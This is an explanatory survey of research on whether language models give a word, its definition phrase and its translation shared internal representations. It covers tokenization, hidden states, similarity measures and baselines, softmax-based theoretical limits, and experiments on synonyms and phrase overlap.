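# Whether language models represent a word and its paraphrase in the same way

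## What it would mean for a word and its paraphrase to share a representation

The word "woman", its definition "adult female human" and its usual French translation "femme" have roughly the same meaning. Large language models translate, define and reword such expressions, mostly correctly, but correct output isn't enough to show how a model produces it. The model might map all three expressions to a single internal representation of their meaning, or it might represent each one separately and learn links between them. The translations would be equally good either way, so telling these possibilities apart requires examining the numbers the model computes between input and output.

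### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several, and where it splits them depends more on the statistics of text than on meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

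The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step that brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, and a small network, the MLP, that then transforms the result. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A three-token phrase therefore produces 96 hidden states, and researchers must choose among them before comparing the phrase with a single word.

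Researchers usually use the last token's representation for the whole phrase. Most models that generate text read from left to right, so each position has access only to the text up to that point. At "adult", the text could still continue with "education"; only the position of "human" has access to the whole phrase. Feucht and colleagues similarly point out that a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" alone when reading "Space Needle", because "Space Jam" and "Space Station" begin the same way. They add that this is not a hard rule, since "The Eiff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower. The argument also doesn't apply to models that read in both directions.

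The main alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens. For whole sentences, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the last-token reading as an impoverished version of what one gets by averaging or joining several tokens. In informal trials, the last-token reading gave similar patterns but a weaker signal. Averaging can lose word order, however. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the mean of the constituent tokens' representations is the same for "black hole" and "hole black". Strictly, this holds for the tokens' fixed starting vectors, since hidden states from later layers carry some trace of word order.

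### How a word of several tokens becomes one thing

There is good evidence that models gather the pieces of a word at its last token. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify from a hidden state the token at that position or just before it. The probes succeeded at most positions, but their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of ordinary words that span several tokens. The researchers call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole. The evidence is indirect, since a loss of information about the tokens does not show what replaced it.

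Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for a single vector that replaces a word's fragments. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them artificially ("ca" and "ts"), and checked which vector in the model's vocabulary was closest to the hidden state of the last fragment. In Llama2-7B, the closest vector was that of the intact word for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. For words without their own token, they inserted the last fragment's hidden state into a new prompt, in place of the whole word, and asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from the best layers, the model reproduced the full word in 64% of cases, but no layer worked for 22.6% of the words. They conclude that the model has an inner lexicon that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but incomplete.

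Later parts of the model use the information that collects at the end of a word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that attend to the ends of multi-token words. When they disabled these heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but not at copying nonsense strings. It also became worse at giving antonyms, so the heads seem to carry word meaning in general rather than specifically sameness of meaning.

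None of these experiments tested a definition phrase such as "adult female human". "Northeastern" and "Star Wars" are fixed units that appear often in training text, so a model can store them. "Adult female human" is rare, and a reader works out its meaning from its parts, so a model's inner lexicon may have no entry for it. If the model does represent the whole phrase's meaning at "human", it has to combine the meanings of the words there, which may succeed less often than looking up a familiar item.

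### Synonyms, definition phrases and translations

Broadly, a paraphrase is any different wording of the same meaning, but kinds of paraphrase differ in what else changes with the wording. Synonyms can be close in length and grammar. "Woman" and "lady" are both single nouns, but "lady" is less common, has a more polite register (the social setting a word belongs to), and connotes good manners.

A definition phrase is longer and much rarer than the word it defines, and it can differ in register too. "Adult female human", for example, has the register of a biology textbook or a legal argument. The words in the phrase also have their own meanings. Even if the hidden state at "human" were identical to the one at "woman", later tokens could still attend to "adult" and "female" directly.

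Translation pairs are words or phrases that a dictionary gives as equivalents. They are often similar in register and in how common each is within its own language, but they differ in language, sometimes in script, and often in number of tokens, as with "pommes de terre" and "potatoes". Their range of senses may also differ. For example, "femme" can mean "wife" as well as "woman". Evidence about translation pairs therefore does not carry over to definition phrases without further argument. A low similarity score between "woman" and "adult female human" could result from differences in length, rarity or register, even if the model recognises that they mean the same thing.

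### Three grades of sharing

To say that two expressions share a representation can mean at least three things.

- **Similar hidden states.** The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*, or *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
- **Common features.** A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as being about a person. Two states may have some features in common and differ in the rest. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features, make such overlaps countable.
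- **Interchangeability.** The hidden state of one expression can take the place of the other's and the model carries on as before. Testing this takes activation patching, that is, copying a state from one run of the model into another and watching the output.

A word and its paraphrase start from different token vectors, so any shared representation has to develop as they pass through the layers. This development is called convergence, and it can occur in one of these senses but not in another.

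Two hidden states can be similar without being interchangeable. As a toy example, suppose each state has just two numbers. The first is large for anything about people, and the second is positive for everyday language and negative for clinical language. Let "woman" be (10, 1) and "adult female human" be (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Suppose also that a later layer's choice between a chatty continuation and a clinical one depends only on the second number. Swapping the two states then reverses the choice. States can also be interchangeable without being similar. Replacing (10, 1) with (−10, 1) would not change that layer's choice, although their cosine similarity is about −0.98.

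Trained networks can represent some properties much more strongly than others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new data, yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. A similarity score computed on that layer would mostly reflect the easy property, though the network's answers depend on both. Small differences can also matter because of where they occur. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that slight changes to a hidden state usually leave a model's output unchanged, but can alter it a great deal at the boundary between two stable regions.

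Theoretical work on comparing whole networks also separates representational similarity from functional similarity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for two-layer linear networks that the same function can arise from different hidden representations, and that the same representations can support different functions. For example, replacing the layer weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden states but not the output. The representations of two expressions inside one model have less freedom to differ, because the same later layers process both. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), concludes that measures of representational and functional similarity cannot in general be expected to correlate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*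 (2026) finds that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, but its definition of representational similarity requires that the full input be recoverable, which a high cosine similarity does not guarantee.

In practice, similarity is still a useful sign. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) fed Llama2-7B the same word whole and in two pieces, and compared the hidden states near the end of the model. Splitting a word is close to a pure change of surface form (letters, script and tokens, as opposed to meaning). The split and whole versions led to the same top prediction for the next token 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the most similar states, and 24% of the time among the least similar fifth. "Advanced" split as "ad" and "vanced" behaved normally, but split as "advance" and "d", it led the model to predict "raft" and "iet", as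 though the "d" had begun a new word. Even in the most similar fifth, more than one word in five gave a different top prediction, although the wording had not changed.

### Whether a definition can match its word

An older objection is that perhaps few words have a definition that matches them exactly. In *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), Katz and Fodor proposed that a dictionary entry should break each sense of a word into semantic markers, such as (Human) and (Male), which recur across the vocabulary, plus a distinguisher for whatever is peculiar to that sense. The entries for "man" and "woman" then differ only in that one has (Male) and the other has (Female). "Bachelor" has four senses, among them a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. Two words are fully synonymous only if their entries agree in every sense. By that standard, "unmarried man" matches only one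 of the four senses of "bachelor", and "femme" is not fully synonymous with "woman". On this kind of theory, a good definition phrase spells out what the word already contains.

Fodor later changed his mind about definitions. In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) argued that accounts without definitions better explain reference, inference, sentence comprehension and concept learning. Pitt (1999) summarises their arguments in *In defense of definitions*. The first is that "blue" implies "coloured", yet no further property can be added to "coloured" to give exactly "blue". The second is that "kill" supposedly means "cause to die", but this definition does not by itself license the step from "John killed Mary" to "Mary died". The third is that if understanding a word meant recovering its definition, the complexity of the definition should affect performance in comprehension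 tests, and Fodor and colleagues found no such effect. They preferred to treat words as primitive, with rules of inference linking "bachelor" to "man". Pitt replies that a word can have structure without having a full definition, so "blue" may contain the notion of colour even though nothing can be added to that notion to define "blue".

The dispute was about human language, but it affects how to interpret a partial match in a model. If exact definitions are rare, a model that represented both expressions perfectly would give "woman" and "adult female human" similar but not identical representations. A similarity below 1 might then correctly reflect a difference in meaning. On Pitt's view, one would expect the two representations to share some features but not all. If words are primitive, the representation of "woman" could have a component that no combination of "adult", "female" and "human"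 supplies, even though the model could still easily get from the phrase to the word.

The size of the shortfall is thus hard to interpret by itself. A more informative test is whether the phrase lies closer to "woman" than to "man" or "girl". Loose descriptions can pass such a test. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" as expressions of the concept MOON, though the second is too loose to be a definition.

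### Why every score needs a mismatched baseline

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without a mismatched baseline, which is the score unrelated expressions get on the same measure. This baseline can be very high because the hidden states of many models point in a narrow range of directions. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, averaged hidden states over the tokens of whole questions and compared random pairs. Their figures imply a mean cosine of about 0.94 between unrelated questions in Qwen3.5-4B and about 0.996 in Llama3.2-1B.

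The baseline cosine similarity varies with the model and with how the representation is read from it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for a Pythia model. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999 in the final state of a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. Using the same model's averaged token outputs instead gave 0.453.

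Park and colleagues correct for this with a simple formula. If *s* is the raw similarity and *μ* the mean similarity of random pairs at the same layer, the corrected score is

(*s* − *μ*) / (1 − *μ*),

which is 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for identical directions. A raw score of 0.95 becomes about 0.17 where the baseline is 0.94, and about 0.94 where the baseline is 0.2.

Random pairs are a lenient comparison for definition phrases. "Adult female human" ends in a word for a person, so its last hidden state may resemble that of "woman" before the model has combined the words in the phrase. "Adult male human" is a stricter comparison because it has the same last word, length and register. If it scores as high against "woman" as the real definition does, the score reflects the topic or format of the phrase. Counts of shared features need the same check, since unrelated English nouns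 will share some features just because they are English nouns. Patching needs it too. If a state from an unrelated word leaves the output just as intact, the swap shows only that the model was not relying on the state that was replaced.

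## What training on next-word prediction gives reason to expect

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so any similarity between the hidden states for a word and its paraphrase must be a by-product. The way the model turns its final hidden state into probabilities firmly limits how similar these hidden states can be at the last layer, but the arguments about earlier layers are less strict.

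### From probabilities to final states

At the end of the network, the model compares its final hidden state with one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Let *f(x)* be the final hidden state at the last token of a text *x*, after any final normalisation step, and let *g(y)* be the output vector of token *y*. The probability that *y* comes next is

*p(y|x)* = exp(*f(x)·g(y)*) / *Z(x)*,

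where *Z(x)* is the sum of exp(*f(x)·g(y)*) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, show that GPT-style transformers fit this form.

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels *Z(x)*. Taking the logarithm then gives

log [*p(y|x)* / *p(y₀|x)*] = *f(x)·*(*g(y)* − *g(y₀)*).

Now suppose that two texts *x* and *x′* give the same log-ratio for every pair of tokens. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

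(*f(x)* − *f(x′)*)*·*(*g(y)* − *g(y₀)*) = 0 for all *y* and *y₀*.

The difference between the two states is therefore at right angles to every difference between output vectors. If the output differences span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two states are identical. If they don't span it, the states may differ in any direction at right angles to all the output differences, with no effect on the output. If even one pair of tokens has a different log-ratio after *x* than after *x′*, the left side is nonzero for that pair, so the states must differ.

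The left-out directions probably don't matter much in practice. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 output vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so it would be surprising if they missed a direction altogether. Marconato and colleagues suspect that differences along such directions are small in trained models, though they note that the differences could in principle be arbitrarily large. They reason that large differences would hide the regular patterns researchers see when they plot these models' main directions of variation.

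### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next token. They are made up for illustration.

| Next token | After "the woman" | After "the adult female human" |
|---|---|---|
| said | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| who | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| whose | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The log-ratio of "said" to "is" is log 4, or about 1.39, after "the woman", and log (1/30), or about −3.40, after the definition phrase. The dot products of the two final states with *g*(said) − *g*(is) must therefore differ by 4.79. "Who" and "whose" are both four times as likely after "the woman" as after the definition phrase, so their ratio is 5 after both phrases, and the two states must have the same dot product with *g*(who) − *g*(whose).

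The minimum distance between the states depends on the length of *g*(said) − *g*(is). If that length is 1, the states are at least 4.79 apart. Their cosine similarity is then at most about 0.89 if both states have length 10, and at most 0.999 if both have length 100. The derivation therefore rules out identical states but allows very similar ones.

Real probabilities would differ for reasons like those in the table. "Said" is more likely in a story and "is" in a textbook. The phrase may also be unfinished, since "the adult female human" can continue with "skeleton". Translation pairs differ more, because the likely next words after "la femme" are French, so the ratio of "est" to "is" is much higher than after "the woman".

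The limit applies only at positions where the predictions differ. If one prompt asks whether the woman is a person, another asks whether the adult female human is a person, and both end in "Answer:", the likely next token is "yes" in both cases, so the final states at the colon can be nearly the same even though those at "woman" and "human" are not.

### When continuations are only similar

Two different texts hardly ever have exactly the same continuations. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) studied a weaker condition, in which the same set of tokens can follow two contexts but in different proportions. They treated the final states as vectors that training can place anywhere, and worked out where they end up as the prediction error approaches its minimum. Under these assumptions, the cosine similarity of the two contexts' final states approaches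 1.

This is compatible with the derivation above. The part of each state that separates possible from impossible next tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that encodes the proportions stays finite, so the first part comes to dominate the state's direction. The researchers found the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. Their main results assume at least as many dimensions as tokens, but large language models have far fewer. A rare phrase also meets the condition poorly, because training text contains only a few of its possible continuations.

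Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a related result for the output vectors of single tokens. If prediction is perfect and the contexts meet a technical condition on how much they vary, two tokens have the same output vector exactly when they occur in the same contexts. The vectors for "woman" and "lady" should therefore be fairly close, while those for "woman" and "femme" should be further apart, because "woman" mostly follows English text and "femme" mostly follows French.

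When prediction is imperfect, Wang's bounds include an error term √(*ε*/*p*), where *ε* is the average prediction error and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token. The measure of difference between contexts never exceeds 1, so the bounds are uninformative unless *ε* is smaller than *p*. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the error must be below 0.0001. The theorem does not cover phrases of several tokens, such as "adult female human", because they have no output vector of their own.

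### A formal definition of paraphrase

Marconato and colleagues also offer what they call a tentative definition of paraphrase for next-token predictors. It concerns questions that follow a text. Let *s* be any text, and let *q₁* and *q₂* be two questions, each with its own set of answer tokens. Then *q₂* is a paraphrase of *q₁* for a given model if there is a constant *β*, not zero, such that every pair of answers *y₀*, *y₁* to the first question has a matching pair *ŷ₀*, *ŷ₁* for the second, with

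log [*p(y₀|s,q₁)* / *p(y₁|s,q₁)*] = *β* · log [*p(ŷ₀|s,q₂)* / *p(ŷ₁|s,q₂)*]

for every text *s*. In their example, the first question is "Is the text written in English?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The second asks the model to reply with A for English or B for not English.

The constant *β* allows the model to be more confident after one wording than after the other. If the model assigns 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" after the first question, and 75% to A and 25% to B after the second, the log-ratios are log 9 and log 3, so *β* is 2. The two questions meet the definition if the same factor of 2 applies to every other text. So whether they count as paraphrases depends on the model, and a pair that any reader would call equivalent can fail to meet the definition.

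From this definition they prove a linear relation between the final states. Let *P₁* be the projection onto the space spanned by the differences between the output vectors of the first question's answers, and let *P₂* be the same for the second. Provided that the states following each question span at least its answer space, the two spaces have the same dimension, and

*P₁f(s,q₁)* = *β O P₂f(s,q₂)*,

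where *O* is an invertible linear map that is the same for every *s*. The part of the final state that decides between the answers therefore carries the same information after either wording, expressed in different coordinates.

With only two possible answers, each space has one dimension, and the result is just that one number is a fixed multiple of another. The definition already assumed this, so the result is more informative when there are many possible answers. The result also does not constrain the rest of the state. The direction for "yes" against "no" may even be at right angles to the direction for A against B, so two questions can be paraphrases in this sense while their final states have a low cosine similarity.

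The definition doesn't directly apply to a word and a phrase that defines it, where the text varies and the question can stay the same, but the softmax derivation gives a similar result. If "woman" and "adult female human" lead to the same log-ratios between the probabilities of the answers to some question, the final states after that question agree along the directions that separate those answers, but they may differ in all other directions.

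### Whether paraphrases should be equally probable

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give a sentence and its paraphrase similar probabilities. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) assume that paraphrases in one language carry the same information, so a model should give them roughly the same probabilities. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, rejects this assumption because most paraphrases are only near-equivalents. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about knowledge of the rules, but "Can you play chess?" may also ask whether a board is at hand or whether playing would be acceptable. The paper therefore sees no theoretical reason for a model to give two paraphrases more similar probabilities than it gives a sentence and its translation.

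The same study scored English sentences and two independent German translations of each, using models each trained on a single language. It compared the total improbability of the English sentences with that of the German ones. For the German total, it used one translation throughout, the other throughout, always the more probable of the two, or always the less probable. English was more probable in every comparison, but the ranking was unstable in samples of up to 100 sentences and settled only at around 500. The researchers left out freer German paraphrases and acknowledge that including them might have changed the ranking. So a model's score for a single sentence seems to depend a good deal on its wording.

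A difference in probability between a word and its paraphrase does not by itself show that the final states differ. "Adult female human" is much less probable than "woman" after "the", but that low probability comes from the model's predictions at "the", "adult" and "female", before it has read "human". The model uses its state at "human" to predict what follows the phrase. The chess example is relevant to that state because phrasings that convey different information usually have different likely continuations. For instance, "No, I left the board at home" is a better answer to the second question than to the first.

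### Why a model of limited size might share anyway

All this concerns only the next token. Later text depends much more on the person it describes than on the wording of the first reference. After either "the woman" or "the adult female human", later sentences will probably use "she" and may mention her job or her children. The model predicts these words using the hidden states it computed earlier.

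A model that represented each wording separately would have to learn every consequence of their shared meaning once per wording. With five wordings and 1,000 consequences, that takes 5,000 links, whereas mapping the five wordings to one representation and attaching the consequences to it takes 1,005. Since a model has a fixed number of parameters, sharing leaves more of them for other uses. Sharing also helps with rare phrases, because a model that has seldom seen "adult female human" can use what it has learned about "woman".

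This argument has some gaps. The model still needs the wording to predict the register of what follows, so it gains only from sharing part of the state. It could also represent the two wordings similarly only at a later position, where it needs the information, and leave the states at "woman" and at the end of "adult female human" quite different. The longer phrase is also so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the training loss, so any sharing would have to come from what the model learned on other phrases.

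An experiment with artificial languages suggests that spare capacity makes the last-layer states of related inputs less similar. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on inputs that had properties in common but only one correct next token each. In the simplest language, an input combining "dark red" and "small circle" had the label "red circle". There were 800 inputs and eight labels, and nothing in the labels indicated that red circles and red squares are both red. Early in training, inputs with the same colour or shape nonetheless had similar last-layer states. After 10,000 passes through the data, this similarity had weakened, especially in larger models, and the states were moving towards a pattern in which only inputs with the same label have similar states.

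Inputs with the same label are like wordings with the same continuation, and these converged. Red circles and red squares are more like "woman" and "adult female human", which are related in meaning but have different next tokens. The similarity between the red shapes at the last layer faded once the model had enough capacity and training time. However, the largest model in the main experiment had eight layers and states of 64 numbers. Large language models also usually go through most of their training text only a few times, so they may never reach the stage where such similarity fades. Zhao and colleagues also found that the shared properties could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

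### Why the middle layers are different

The softmax derivation applies directly only to the final state. Its implications for the middle layers depend on the words before the last token, because each layer can use the states at all earlier positions.

The phrases "the woman" and "the lady" differ only in their last token. If a model's states at that token were identical at any layer, such as layer 15, every later computation would be identical too, and so would the predictions. So if the predictions differ at all, the states must differ at least slightly at every layer.

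The words before "human" in "the adult female human" differ from those before "woman". Later layers can still use "adult" and "female", so a model could have the same state at "human" and "woman" in a middle layer and still make different predictions. The same holds for translation pairs in running text, where the preceding words show which language to continue in. This is consistent with the finding that the representations of translations are most similar in the middle layers.

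An exact match between the two representations is still practically impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely get different final states at the last token. The proof covers transformers with smooth components and random starting weights, and holds after any finite amount of ordinary training. The argument extends to middle layers, because a network cut off at a middle layer is a smaller network of the same kind. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to output probabilities, which would mean that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same log-ratios.

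Nikolaou and colleagues also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion in total, and found no two prompts with the same state in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. The prompts were samples of web text, encyclopedia articles and code rather than paraphrases. The theorem also sets no minimum distance, so two states can differ and still be very close.

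In theory, then, a word and its definition phrase can't have identical states at the last layer wherever their continuations differ. In the middle layers, their states can be arbitrarily close but not identical. They may not be close at any layer, though, because the capacity argument explains why a shared representation would be useful but doesn't show that training finds one.

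## How similar words and phrases of one language are inside a model

The theory does not determine how similar the hidden states of a word and its paraphrase are in practice. Since 2020, researchers have measured this similarity directly for synonyms, short phrases and whole sentences, but they have seldom compared a single word with a phrase that defines it. The scores depend heavily on the similarity measure and on whether the two expressions share words.

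### Cosine, centering, RSA and CKA

Cosine similarity compares two particular states, but in many models even unrelated states score high. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) computed the cosine for about 6.4 billion pairs of words. Random pairs scored higher with vectors from Meta's LLaMA than with older word vectors. LLaMA's scores distinguished words related in form from random pairs, but did so poorly for words related in meaning.

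Mean-centering reduces this problem. It subtracts the average vector of a reference set from every vector before taking cosines. As a toy example, suppose that a model's states have three numbers:

- "woman" is (10, 1, 0)
- "adult female human" is (10, 0.8, 0.4)
- "teapot" is (10, −1, 0.2)

The raw cosine with "woman" is 0.999 for the definition phrase and 0.980 for "teapot". Both scores are high mainly because all three vectors have 10 as their first component. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors, (10, 0.27, 0.2), leaves (0, 0.73, −0.2) for "woman", (0, 0.53, 0.2) for the phrase and (0, −1.27, 0) for "teapot". The cosine with "woman" is then about 0.81 for the phrase and −0.96 for "teapot".

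The result of centering depends on the reference set. Centered vectors add up to zero, so centering two different vectors makes them exact opposites, whatever they mean. With three, at least one pair must have a negative cosine, so the −0.96 partly reflects how few vectors there are. If the set contains only words for people, centering removes whatever those words share, and "woman" and "man" may end up far apart. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used the mean over 5,000 common nouns. Centering can change which of two pairs is more similar, unlike Park and colleagues' baseline correction, which rescales all scores at a layer in the same way.

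Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two whole sets of states. Suppose a researcher has the states for *n* words and for the definitions of the same *n* words. Let *S*₁(*i*, *j*) be the similarity between words *i* and *j*, and *S*₂(*i*, *j*) the similarity between their definitions. RSA computes the correlation

*r* = corr(*S*₁(*i*, *j*), *S*₂(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

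For example, suppose the similarities are 0.8 for "woman" and "man", 0.1 for "woman" and "teapot", and 0.2 for "man" and "teapot". If the similarities between their definitions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.55, *r* is above 0.99, because the definitions are more alike overall but their similarities follow almost the same pattern.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) serves a similar purpose. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of numbers with one row for each word and each definition respectively, after centering. Then

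CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine between two lists, one with the dot products of all pairs of words and the other with those of all pairs of definitions. CKA is 1 if one set is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other.

RSA and CKA measure whether definitions are arranged relative to one another in the same way as words are. Neither compares a word directly with its own definition. If a model rotated the states of all definition phrases by 90 degrees, both measures could give perfect scores even though every word was at right angles to its definition. When there are few items, CKA should also be compared with a baseline, such as its value after the definitions are shuffled among the words. For 50 items and states of 4,096 numbers, two sets of unrelated random vectors have a CKA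 of about 0.99, because the vectors in each set are nearly at right angles to one another.

### Removing word overlap as a cue

Two phrases can have similar states because they mean the same thing or because they share words. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tried to separate these explanations. They tested two-word phrases such as "average person" and "ordinary citizen" in five small transformers of the time, including BERT, a Google model that reads in both directions.

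They first correlated the cosines between phrases with human ratings of similarity for 3,345 pairs. The cosines matched the ratings well, especially when the researchers averaged the states of a phrase's tokens. They then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same two words in opposite order. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" as very similar (0.812 on a scale from 0 to 1) but "law school" and "school law" much less so (0.382). A measure based only on which words are present would give both pairs the same score. On such pairs the correlations often fell to about zero. They were higher when the phrases were in full sentences, but never reached 0.3.

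The smaller set might have a narrower range of ratings, which would lower any correlation. A separate test by Yu and Ettinger avoids this problem. They trained a small classifier to decide from two phrases' states whether the phrases are paraphrases, and its accuracy was very high on the original data. In the controlled data, every pair shared half its words, whether or not it was a paraphrase. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. On this data, accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and reached only about 60% when the phrases appeared in sentences.

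The models did well at matching phrases to single words. The state for "horse ran" was usually closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the state for "color ran" was usually closer to "dissolve". However, the test had only 16 phrase-word pairs, and Yu and Ettinger suspect that associations between individual words could explain the result, since "horse" alone is related to "gallop".

Word overlap can distort comparisons between definition phrases. "Adult male human" shares two of its three words with "adult female human", so a model that relies on word content would place them close together despite their different meanings. Overlap cannot inflate the similarity score between "woman" and "adult female human", because they have no words in common.

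### Training a model to look past the wording

Wang, Thompson and Iyyer (2021), in *Phrase-BERT*, tried to correct BERT's reliance on overlap with further training. They took 100,000 phrases and used another language model to generate a paraphrase of each without reusing its content words. For "complete control", one result was "full power of the system". They also replaced a word in each phrase with a random one and paraphrased the result, which gave a phrase of different meaning and equally different wording. Training then minimised

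*J* = max(0, 1 − ‖*p* − *p*⁻‖ + ‖*p* − *p*⁺‖),

where *p*, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the vectors for the phrase, its paraphrase and the phrase of different meaning. The loss is zero once the paraphrase is closer than the other phrase by at least 1. A second round of training brought phrases closer to the passages in which they occur.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Sentence-BERT is an earlier variant that other researchers had trained on pairs of sentences.

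| Task | BERT | Sentence-BERT | Phrase-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a two-word phrase to one of five words | 42.6 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
| Recognise paraphrases | 86.2 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| Recognise paraphrases, with overlap controlled | 60.1 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Recognise paraphrases among longer texts with heavy overlap | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.9 |

The matching task, in which the right answer for "learned person" is "pundit", comes closest to comparing a word with its definition. It resembles reverse-dictionary experiments, in which a model infers a word from its description, but here the model's vectors only have to rank five given words. Ordinary BERT matched fewer than half of the phrases correctly, but guessing would match only 20%, so BERT already placed many phrases near the right word. The gain from further training shows that BERT's architecture can support better phrase vectors than next-word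 or fill-in-the-blank training produced.

Phrase-BERT still places some phrases close together that aren't paraphrases. For "pulls the trigger", BERT's nearest phrases include "pulled the trigger". Phrase-BERT's include "picks up his gun" and "takes aim", which have different wording but describe other moments in the same scene.

In *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022) measured the cosine similarity between BERT's embeddings of paraphrases. Single words that human raters considered perfect paraphrases had an average cosine of 0.76 at the last layer. "Garbage" and "trash" scored 0.96, but "fervor" and "enthusiasm" scored only 0.52. Surface form clearly mattered, since "1.350" and "1.35" scored 0.92 while "79.0" and "seventy-nine" scored 0.53. One of the lowest scores, 0.32, was for the acronym "the ohchr" and the longer phrase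 that spells it out, "the high commissioner for human rights". Acronyms are unusual words, and recognising this one takes specific knowledge, so the pair may be a harder case than "woman" and its definition.

These are raw cosines, and the same study has a rough baseline for them. When a word appeared in both phrases of a paraphrase but played a different part in each, its scores centred on about 0.5. "Fervor" and "enthusiasm" were therefore hardly closer than two unrelated uses of "the". Position alone also affected the scores. "Action" scored just 0.28 between "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation".

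Burdick and colleagues found that BERT's representations of different words became more similar in later layers, whether or not the words had matching roles in a paraphrase. The increase is therefore not evidence that BERT was recognising synonyms.

### Wording in more recent models

Larger models trained on next-word prediction still show the effect of overlap. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which developers train specifically to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. Each test item consisted of a text, a paraphrase and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. For instance:

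- Text: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes an item only if the text and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Random distances would pass a third of the time. The test used 4,752 items based on image captions and 125,000 comparisons based on factual statements. Failures caused by overlap occurred at every depth of the general-purpose models. They were most common around the middle and rarer in the later layers, though still frequent there for the captions. The embedding models were almost perfect on the factual statements, where the distractor names a different person or place. They did poorly on the captions when only an attribute or a relation had changed, as in "inside" and "outside".

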